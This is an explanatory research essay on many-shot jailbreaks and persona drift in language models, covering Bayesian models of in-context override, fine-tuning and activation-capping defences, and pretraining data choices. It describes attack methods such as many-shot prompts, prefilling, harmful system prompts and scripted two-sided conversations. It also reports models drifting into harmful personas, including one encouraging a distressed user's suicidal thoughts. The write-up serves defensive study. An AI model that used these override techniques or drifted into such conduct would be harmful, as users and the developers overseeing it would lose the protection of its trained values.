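Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) that the model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but regressed slightly in two areas close to in-context override. It was somewhat more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and to prefilling, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply. Adversa AI, a security company, found that an attack using a few in-context examples succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5.4 but never against the older GPT-5. This is one company's test of one technique, but it suggests that a newer model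 can be easier to override with examples than its predecessor.

OpenAI says that its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. It credits Astra's resistance to jailbreaks mainly to new robustness training. An overall refusal rate can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, researchers would need to measure many-shot curves on models that differ only in their pretraining data, before and after the same post-training.

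## Can training change how much each example counts?

Post-training usually moved the start of the many-shot curve without changing its slope. One explanation is that the model in effect infers what kind of speaker it is imitating. Each example in the prompt is then evidence about that speaker, and a trained value is a strong starting expectation that enough evidence can outweigh. This account uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, and separates three quantities that training might change.

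### Prior, ratio and weight

Suppose the assistant in the prompt is either a polite character or a rude one. Before any examples, the model's training implies some *prior odds* that the character is rude, say one to a million. Then the prompt shows a rude reply. If a rude character would give such a reply five times as often as a polite one, the *likelihood ratio* is 5, and by Bayes' theorem the reply multiplies the odds by 5. Each further rude reply multiplies them by 5 again.

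A real model may draw more or less from each example than this ideal calculation would. The formula therefore includes a third quantity, K, for the weight each example carries:

odds of the rude character = prior odds × ratio^(K × n)

Here n is the number of examples. With K at 1, each example counts in full. With K at 0.5, it takes two examples to do the work of one, and with K at 0 the examples have no effect. (This K is unrelated to the floor of the power law, which has the same letter.) The odds become even when

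n = log(1 / prior odds) / (K × log(ratio))

| Change | Prior odds | Ratio | K | Examples until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10^6 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Lower prior | 1 in 10^12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Lower weight | 1 in 10^6 | 5 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Lower ratio | 1 in 10^6 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

If training makes the rude character a million times less likely at the start, it takes only about nine more examples to bring that character out. For the model to withstand 300 examples through the prior alone, training would have to lower the character's starting odds to about 1 in 10^210. Cutting K to about 1/35 of its value would have the same effect.

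A tester who records only how many examples it takes for the model to become rude can't tell these changes apart, but the full curve can help. A lower prior delays the switch to rudeness without slowing it. Moving the odds from 100 to 1 against rudeness to 100 to 1 in favour takes about six examples with either prior in the table, and about twelve if K is halved. Separating K from the ratio is harder, because halving K has exactly the same effect on the odds as replacing a ratio of 5 with its square root, 2.24. To do it, a researcher also needs to know how probable the examples are under each character. Those probabilities also determine the level at which the curve flattens. If the rude character is rude only 60% of the time, the chance of a rude reply levels off at 60%, however long the prompt is.

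### What post-training changed

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law of this kind and fitted it to real curves. They first trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with up to 16 layers, on text from five different hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. They then placed a growing number of short passages from one of these processes in the context and measured the probability that the transformer gave to the correct next symbol.

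The fitted terms roughly matched what the researchers had put into the data. All five authors were equally common in the data, and the fitted priors were close to equal. K tended to be higher when each passage was longer and so more informative. When the researchers fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian one had the smallest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law.

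They then trained the models to favour one author. With supervised fine-tuning on that author's text, the prior shifted abruptly once the amount of data passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior a great deal but left the model's knowledge of the other four authors largely intact, so examples could still bring back their styles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, altered the model's knowledge of all five authors by lowering the probabilities it gave each author's typical symbols, including the favoured author's. That would limit how fully examples could revive an unwanted style, but it also damaged the wanted one.

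Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using harmful requests and personality questions. Tuning lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviours. But in both versions, the fitted probability that the unsafe behaviour was the current task still rose with enough examples until it levelled off. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may involve too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior. If so, that is an argument for intervening earlier, though they did not test it.

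The evidence that models work this way is limited, because other formulas fit the data about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Their derivation also assumes identical examples, and the fitted values depend on how many terms the researcher lets vary. A version with more free terms fitted the small models' curves slightly better but had nearly four times the error when predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. The claim that tuning changed the prior is therefore an interpretation of a curve's shape, and another formula might describe the same curve differently.

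### Moving the prior directly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide better evidence that the prior is a separate quantity, because they changed it without changing the prompt. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist, while varying the strength of the steering. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log-odds of an answer in character by an amount proportional to its strength, whatever the number of examples. They described the results with

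log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

where b is the log of the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, γ is the evidence per example and α is a discount on further examples. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the new character to become the more likely one. However, the experiment allowed only two characters, and in at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

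The discount matters a great deal. With α at 0, the formula is the same as the simple Bayesian one. With α at 0.5, the average weight of an example is down to a tenth by the hundredth example. In the worked example, the odds would then become even after 74 examples instead of 9. Lowering the prior odds from 1 in 10^6 to 1 in 10^12 would quadruple that to 295, whereas without a discount it only doubled the number. A strong prior is therefore worth more in a model that discounts repetition. Raising α to 0.75 and leaving the prior alone would delay the change to about 5,400 examples. (These values of α are invented.)

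A model might discount later examples because they overlap with earlier ones, just as we learn little more about a speaker from three hundred insults in the same style than from thirty. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* includes a penalty for this overlap in its formula. In its tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, text attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time when the harmful examples came from one category and 58.6% when they came from eight.

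### Why a small prior is not enough

In the simple formula, any prior above zero loses eventually. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this. They write the probabilities a model assigns to text as a mixture:

P = w × P(bad) + (1 − w) × P(good)

The share w of the badly behaved component can be tiny. An attacker can make the whole model behave almost like that component with a prompt of about

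(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences sampled from it. Here ε is how close the attacker wants to get, and d is the least evidence that each sentence gives, on average, for the bad component over the good one. As in the worked example, the length depends on the logarithm of the prior divided by the evidence per item.

The proof assumes that the model is such a mixture, with w above zero. It also assumes that sentences from the bad component keep providing evidence however many have come before, although it can be extended to cases where this evidence shrinks as a power law. The bad component must stay bad after every possible prompt, and the context window must be long enough for the attack.

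For several behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) at between 18 and 30, which puts w between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With estimates of d between 5 and 20, a handful of sentences would be enough. For a disagreeable personality in Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated three sentences, close to the number the attack actually took. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the researchers used a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for one of them.

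They also show that a conversation is harder to subvert than a single prompt, because the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component. The attacker has to write more text to offset them. An attacker can avoid this problem with a many-shot prompt that scripts both sides of the conversation.

One of Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggests that post-training could partly offset its own benefit. The estimated d was about five times as large in the tuned model as in the pretrained one. They conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour less likely but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so each bad example counts for more. Suppose a rude character is rude in half its replies and a polite one in 1 reply out of 100. The likelihood ratio is 50, and four examples take prior odds of one in a million past even. If training makes the polite character lapse only once in 10,000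 replies and lowers the prior odds to 1 in 10^12, the ratio rises to 5,000 and four examples are still enough. Removing exceptions to a value therefore doesn't automatically make it harder to override. In practice, tuned models do usually take longer to override than base models, so the lower prior probably has the larger effect.

### When the prompt mixes good and bad examples

Evidence can also push the odds back towards the polite character, so good examples in the prompt should help. Dai and Patel (2026) tested a related case in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* Their prompts mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering ordinary ones, and none showed a refusal. If a model learns only that "the assistant does what people ask", both kinds of example should make it more likely to answer a harmful request.

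The two kinds of example did not have the same effect in any model. Adding ordinary examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to comply with a harmful request. It made no significant difference to OLMo-3.1-32B and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply. The same helpful answer can therefore be evidence for a harmless assistant in one model and for one that obeys any request in another.

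Training can also change what an example is evidence for. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at several stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary examples in the prompt made OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests. This effect disappeared after DPO and did not return after reinforcement learning. The result is from only one model, but it shows that post-training can change the influence of an example in the prompt.

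The order of the examples also mattered. The simple formula can't explain this, because multiplying by the same ratios in a different order gives the same odds. With 32 examples of each kind, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The 2026 study of posterior reweighting concluded that accumulated evidence matters rather than its placement, but it spread the same examples over several turns and didn't compare orders in this way. So a single weight K is at best an average over positions in the prompt.

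Dai and Patel also found that a model can learn one thing from its examples while rejecting another. When every example answer began with "Answer:", Llama began 87% of its refusals the same way, which is close to what selective weakening would look like. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused, so refusing seems to stop it from learning from the examples more generally.

### A fine-tuning method that flattened the slope

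Unlike Anil and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery changed the slope by training on many-shot prompts, using about 4,000 fine-tuning examples in all. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied appropriately 3% or 4% of the time after 48 insulting examples, as judged by two language models. Afterwards it did so at least 97% of the time, and the slope of the insult curve was about zero. The model did as well as before on an unrelated puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples.

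These results call for some caution. The model was fine-tuned on prompts with up to 65 insulting examples and tested on prompts with no more than 48, so the test never went beyond the lengths used in training. Anil and colleagues ran a harder test, training on up to ten examples and testing on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery instead attribute their result to including attacks with made-up speaker labels. On one set of harmful requests, the slope became shallower but not flat, and they estimate that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, more than fit in the 8,192 tokens they used. In long harmless conversations, the judges also preferred the original model's replies to the fine-tuned model's by more than two to one.

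The Bayesian account suggests how this could work without any general loss of in-context learning. The fine-tuning data contained a pattern that is probably rare in ordinary text: a long run of bad replies followed by a good one. A hypothesis in which the assistant stays rude and one in which it recovers at the end make the same predictions about the examples, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many examples are added. Their relative probability then depends only on how common each ending was in training.

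If such conversations were moved into pretraining, the model would normally learn to predict every token, including the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery tried something similar by also training on some of the bad replies in the prompt. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to misbehave. A developer could avoid this problem by leaving the bad replies out of the training signal, as Şahin and colleagues did with repeated tokens.

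### Which term could pretraining data move?

None of these researchers varied the pretraining data and then measured the prior, the ratio and the weight separately, so what follows is inference from the formulas and the earlier experiments.

The frequency of a behaviour in the corpus should mainly affect its prior. That makes filtering a weak tool against long prompts. If a developer removed 99% of the rude dialogue and the prior odds fell in proportion, an attacker with a likelihood ratio of 5 would need only three more examples. Removing all of it could matter more, because the model would have no rude character to recognise. In the calculations by Gibson and colleagues for random sequences, an ideal predictor needed about 100 steps to identify a process it had memorised. A predictor that had to work out the process from the sequence itself needed about 10,000 steps to do nearly as well.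 But a language model could probably assemble a rude character from related material, so complete removal may be impossible in practice. (A Zipfian mixture of characters would keep many rare ones available, with a small prior for each.)

Burstiness, the number of classes and the reliability of repeated pairs in the training data probably affect K, since they determine how much a model gains from using its context. These statistics aren't specific to conduct, so reducing them would most likely weaken in-context learning in general.

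Changing how consistently people behave within a document is more promising. It should affect the likelihood ratio, much as 1% of inconsistent facts made copying slightly less reliable than memory in the biography experiment. It could also cap the odds. Suppose a speaker in the corpus who has just been rude is polite in the next reply 30% of the time, whatever came before. A model that has learned this should never give a rude reply a probability above 70%, even after hundreds of insults. The model should also give more weight to recent replies, since older ones are weaker evidence of the speaker's current mood, and Dai and Patel found such a preference.

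Training could reduce the influence of some kinds of examples and not others, because some features of text persist more than others. A document in French nearly always stays in French, but a rude speaker may become polite. If models learn these rates separately, a corpus in which speakers often recover from rudeness would weaken the influence of insults without affecting translation. But to keep the chance of another rude reply below 5% by this means alone, speakers in the corpus would have to recover more than 95% of the time, and people in real arguments rarely recover.

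## Does persona drift have the same cause?

The lonely user described earlier never gave the assistant examples of how a soulmate talks, so persona drift may have a different cause from many-shot attacks. If it does, training data that weakens the influence of examples might not reduce it.

Marks and colleagues explain the assistant's behaviour with the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

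Some fine-tuning results support this. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests began to express a desire to harm people, but the effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is just following instructions. On this account, the training changed what sort of character the Assistant seemed to be.

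If Marks and colleagues are right, a conversation can cause drift without containing any bad behaviour. People usually confide in friends, so a confession makes the next speaker more likely to be a friend. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains assistants, and it doesn't predict how fast drift happens or whether it builds up.

### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

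*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, measured how well a chatbot followed instructions in its system prompt, not how well it kept its trained character. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the instruction.

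Across 200 conversations, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues proposed that attention decay causes persona drift. They tracked the share of attention that one head in a smaller Llama model gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Dilution by the growing text would instead have lowered the share smoothly with every token. The researchers note that this only shows that attention decay and drift happen together.

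They then increased the attention to the system prompt directly. If the prompt's share of the attention is π, their method changes it to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its instructions better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, although more attention to an instruction would probably strengthen its effect no matter what had weakened it.

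### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured drift away from the trained character itself, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its internal activations for each role. These averages varied most along one axis, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant was close to the reviewers and consultants.

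The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles. A reply's position on this axis shows how strongly the model is representing its usual character. Much of this structure exists before post-training. Gemma's base model had almost the same main dimensions as its post-trained version, and pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves as therapists or consultants more often. This fits the persona selection model well.

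To measure drift, the researchers had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models, whichever AI played the user. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had earlier found that agents drifted when two of them discussed 36 personal themes, and that larger models drifted more.

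After playing a role far from the Assistant, a model was also more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn (the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and models playing the demon complied more. A low position on the axis means that the usual character has weakened, but it doesn't show what has replaced it.

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, drift is less gradual than it looks, and a coding question might bring the Assistant persona back immediately.

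This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because a conversation with a message about grief has probably been about grief for a while. Sending the same message at the start of a new conversation would show how much the earlier messages matter.

### Does coding cause drift?

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find drift in coding. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly of software work, between people and the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points they copied the conversation so far, told a model to set the task aside and asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after the same length of meaningless filler. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the default assistant's manner. In one pair of answers, the model said after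 filler that it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. Among newer models tested in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about zero for GPT-6.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judge models disagreed about whether the average was even positive. They agreed better on which models drifted more.

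Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both tested Qwen 3 32B, so a difference in models can't explain why their results disagree. The model stayed near the Assistant end in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but in ContextEcho it had an average gap of 0.47 points, and the gap was positive in every session. The two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's activations while it answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself, and scored the style of its answer. A model can work like an ordinary assistant and still talk more freely about itself when someone changes the subject.

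Ding and colleagues say they measured this outward manner, not a hidden persona. Answers to factual questions such as "Are you a person?" hardly changed. Choosing Python is also harmless, so the result doesn't show that a long coding session weakens honesty or the tendency to refuse.

A short reminder that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences, with an example of a terse answer, largely restored its usual manner. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. A similarly structured exchange about converting units raised it to 2.00, so part of the improvement came from having any fresh, orderly exchange. The reminder also came close to giving the model the answer that the judge rewarded. The result shows that the model could still follow an instruction after a long session, much as a warning at the end of a many-shot prompt can restore refusals.

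### Evidence about the speaker, or fading instructions?

Researchers have suggested several causes, and more than one could be at work in the same conversation. They predict different things.

| Possible cause | As the conversation goes on | Where the model ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about who is speaking | Drift grows while messages add new evidence | The character that best fits the conversation |
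| Fading attention to instructions | Instructed behaviour weakens, whatever the subject | The trained default |
| Imitation of earlier replies | Small departures build on one another | Depends on what the early replies were like |
| Attraction to common patterns | Drift levels off | Much the same place from different starting points |

The subject of the conversation mattered in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which favours the explanation that drift comes from evidence about the speaker. ContextEcho also gives this explanation some support. Shuffling a session's contents changed the drift very little, as the simple Bayesian formula predicts. Unrelated real sessions caused similar drift, so the model seems to respond to the general kind of conversation.

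However, the gap in ContextEcho was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. If every turn counted as fresh evidence, the gap should have grown. The Bayesian account can fit this result only if later turns count as much weaker evidence than earlier ones.

Changing the pretraining data could plausibly help with this cause. In ordinary text, people often respond to a confession with warmth and intimacy. A corpus could include more conversations in which a nurse or librarian hears a confession and responds kindly while staying in that role. A confession would then be weaker evidence that the person replying is a close friend. The relevant statistic is how consistently speakers keep to their roles when the other person's tone changes, and nobody has tested its effect on drift. Burstiness and the number of rare words have no such obvious connection to drift.

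Fading attention to a system prompt can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because their models had no system prompt. It does help explain why models lose personas assigned in a system prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned towards their default behaviour, especially when users asked for practical help. They also refused harmful requests more often, so in this case losing the instruction moved them towards their trained values.

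Removing the instruction completely can have the same result. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated why an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, had started to treat Paul as somebody else. A software fault had dropped Paul's description from the system prompt after the first turn. In a reconstruction that included automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions failed without the description, and none of 20 failed with it. When asked who was speaking, agents without the description usually said they were Claude.

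The conversation alone was sometimes enough to maintain the persona. After a human exchange with many references to Paul, the model kept the persona in its next reply in all 20 sessions that lacked the description. Fading instructions therefore don't fully explain drift, even for assigned personas.

Experiments with reminders support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. An instruction written to correct whatever had just gone wrong reduced it by 87%. If the model had only lost track of the description, repeating it should have worked about as well as the tailored instruction. But each intervention applied to only one reply,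 so the reminders' partial effects don't rule out fading attention to the description.

Pretraining on more long documents that follow an opening instruction throughout might teach a model to keep following its system prompt. This would help developers who put safety rules there, but it would also give the context more influence, including any instructions an attacker placed at the start. It would therefore offer little protection for values stored in the weights.

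### Imitation of its own replies

Drift would most resemble a many-shot attack if each odd reply made the next more likely. Something similar happens with mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's earlier errors lead to more errors in long, simple tasks, and that showing it only the most recent turns improves its performance. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the effect doesn't depend on model size but disappears in thinking mode, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families on six datasets and found that behaviours tend to persist from turn to turn. This persistence was strongly correlated with patterns in the models' internal representations.

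The best way to test for imitation is to change the model's earlier replies and leave the user's messages alone. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in 2,973 task conversations by replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged." Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations, but most replacements made no difference. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly reports that models often do about as well with less of the conversation history, and that removing their own replies can partly restore performance in mathematics.

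A few replies therefore seem to matter much more than the rest. In a many-shot attack, by contrast, the probability of a bad reply rises steadily as examples accumulate. But these experiments measured task success, so they could have missed small changes in character.

The same method could test what causes persona drift. Researchers could take a therapy-like conversation in which the model drifted, replace its replies with plain, kind ones, and measure where its next reply falls on the Assistant Axis. If the model returned to the Assistant end, its original replies had been sustaining the drift. If it stayed far from that end, the user's messages were probably enough to sustain it.

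If imitation is the main cause of drift, any data that makes a model resist many-shot attacks should also reduce drift, because the model would be learning from examples in both cases. Text in which speakers recover after an odd or rude remark would be a natural choice. But developers may have easier options, such as trimming old replies from the context or letting the model reason before it answers.

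### Attraction to common patterns

Some conversations seem to settle into patterns specific to the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations started out alike, but each model's conversations ended in their own region of an embedding space, where texts with similar content and style lie close together. The regions remained distinct when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When different models debated each other, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

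The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in Claude Opus 4. When two copies talked to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with very few words. This may have happened because each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If so, imitation contributed to the outcome along with the model's habits.

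Personas can also drift toward the trained Assistant. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed assigned personas for 100 turns and found that sarcastic ones became less hostile and cold ones became warmer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off and that reminders of the goal reduce it.

Suppose each turn pushes a model 2 units from its default persona, and the model recovers 20% of its current distance. The drift settles at 10 units, where the push and the recovery are equal. If the context pushed half as hard, the drift would settle at 5. Weakening in-context learning in general could therefore limit drift, but the model would also adapt less to everything else in its context.

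Changing which characters and conversations are common in the training data could plausibly change which persona a model drifts towards. This is close to the idea of installing a persona in pretraining. A stronger tendency to return to a warm persona would help the model recover from a hostile one, but would also make it harder for a company to keep a deliberately blunt one.

### Limiting drift without new training data

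Lu and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour with activation capping, which leaves both the training data and the weights alone. It sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

new activations = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's current activations, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the minimum position along it. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 7, the method adds 3 units toward the Assistant. If the position is 12, it changes nothing. The researchers applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

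This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to adopt a harmful persona, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also prevented harm in several simulated conversations, including one in which Llama had drifted into encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. But the four tests didn't cover fiction or role-play, where a user may have good reason to want a character very unlike the Assistant.

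## Have these statistics been changed in real language models?

Developers change some of these statistics whenever they prepare a corpus, usually for other reasons. A model trains on sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens, but most web documents are much shorter. Fewer than 5% of the documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, are longer than 2,000 tokens (Shi, Min et al., 2023, *In-context Pretraining*). Developers therefore pack several documents into each sequence. They choose which documents go together, whether the model can attend to earlier documents in the sequence, and whether to delete near-copies. These choices affect how often words recur within a sequence and how much the earlier text helps to predict the later text.

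Most researchers who studied these choices wanted models to use their context more. The proposal requires models to use it less, and reversing the same methods doesn't reliably achieve that.

### Placing related documents together

Developers have usually packed documents in random order, so an article about the World Cup may follow a recipe that does nothing to help predict it. Shi and colleagues sorted 235 million web documents so that similar ones were neighbours. A retrieval model found the ten documents most similar to each one. An algorithm then traced a path through the corpus, moving each time to the most similar document it had not yet used. The researchers cut this path into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each document appeared only once, so the sorting changed which documents appeared together but not the overall word frequencies.

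Models with up to 7 billion parameters were trained on the sorted corpus and on the same documents in random order. With 32 examples in the prompt, average accuracy on seven classification tasks was 71.3% for the sorted corpus and 66.0% for the random one. The sorted corpus also made models follow the prompt more often when it conflicted with what they had learned, raising scores on two tests of such conflicts from 39.6% to 45.8% and from 48.4% to 56.2%. Recall without supporting documents was unchanged on one set of questions and fell from 49.3% to 48.0% on another.

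This is good evidence that document order affects how a language model of useful size handles knowledge conflicts, but it is weaker evidence about many-shot attacks. The advantage on classification stayed about the same as the number of examples grew, and accuracy levelled off after 32. That looks more like a change in the curve's starting point than in its slope, although classification accuracy is a crude substitute for the log-likelihood of a reply.

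Reversing the method gives random order, which was already the usual practice. A developer could go further by pairing documents that disagree, such as two news reports with different casualty figures, so that copying from the first would sometimes fail to predict the second. This would resemble the 1% of wrong values in the biography experiment. To shape conduct, the developer could pair a hostile thread with a civil one on the same subject. Both ideas are untested, and the first could also teach a model to distrust accurate documents.

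Sorting by similarity also puts near-duplicates next to each other, so Shi and colleagues removed them. When they kept the near-duplicates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia rose from 7.3 to 8.3, slightly worse than the 8.2 for random order. They suggest that the model might copy the previous document, which makes training unstable. Deduplication therefore removes some of the most reliable repetition in a corpus, but many developers already deduplicate their data, so there may be little left to gain from it.

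### Hiding unrelated documents

Developers can also use masking, which stops the model from attending to earlier documents in the same sequence. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared masking with three ways of packing documents, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens. The table gives the results for sequences of 8,192 tokens. A lower share of distinct token pairs means more repetition.

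| What the model could see | Distinct token pairs | Accuracy with examples | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 64.8% | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| Random documents from one source | 64.6% | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| Related documents | 63.5% | 69.5% | 8.2% |
| One document at a time (masking) | 79.9% | 71.2% | 11.0% |

Related documents helped, as they had for Shi and colleagues. But masking gave the best accuracy with examples in the prompt, even though it left the model much less repetition to learn from. If only repetition mattered, masking should have weakened in-context learning.

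Zhao and colleagues attribute this to distraction from irrelevant text. When they put an unrelated document before another one, the models trained without masking still gave the unrelated document 45% to 52% of their attention 256 tokens into the second. Two conditions in the table, masking and random documents from one source, were almost equally bursty by the researchers' measure but differed by five points in accuracy. The researchers conclude that burstier sequences may have helped in the other comparisons because those sequences contained less irrelevant text.

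Masking also improved recall, whereas in the character experiments changes that favored context usually weakened memory. Some of this improvement may come from better use of examples rather than better memory, because the recall test put 48 example questions in the prompt. With shorter sequences and 12 example questions, recall rose only from 10.3% to 11.6%. Still, letting a model see unrelated documents is a poor way to weaken the influence of context, because it also made the models worse at reading comprehension and predicting text.

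The models trained without masking learned to treat the marker between documents as a sign that the earlier text mattered less. When the researchers replaced the marker with a line break, these models' perplexity rose by about 14%, while perplexity hardly changed for the model trained with masking. Packing can therefore teach a model to discount its context when it sees a particular cue. But the model would discount a French word list before the marker as much as a list of insults, so selective weakening would need a cue that distinguishes them.

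Later work mostly supports masking. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, found it effective, and *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) used it by default after seeing better performance. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) found that packed training needed more documents to converge, and that the difference disappeared when the model could not attend across documents. With masking, the order of documents within a sequence no longer affects what the model can copy, so a developer would have to change the documents themselves.

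### Longer sequences and synthetic text

Longer sequences have room for more repetition. In Zhao and colleagues' randomly packed data, the share of distinct token pairs fell from 71.8% to 64.8% when sequences grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. In-context learning accuracy did not improve with the longer sequences. It was 63.5% at 2,048 tokens and 62.4% at 8,192, although the test at 8,192 allowed 48 examples instead of 20. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in small models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, but training on sequences that short would not produce a commercially viable assistant.

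Synthetic text gives developers more direct control over these statistics. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up to 32 rephrasings of each web document, then joined them with the original into one long "megadoc". A sequence of 4,096 tokens holds five or six average rephrasings, so it repeats the same content in different words. For models with 300 million parameters, training on megadocs gave the same prediction error as training on 1.64 times as much real data, compared with 1.48 times when the rephrasings were shuffled separately. The largest gains were on long documents.

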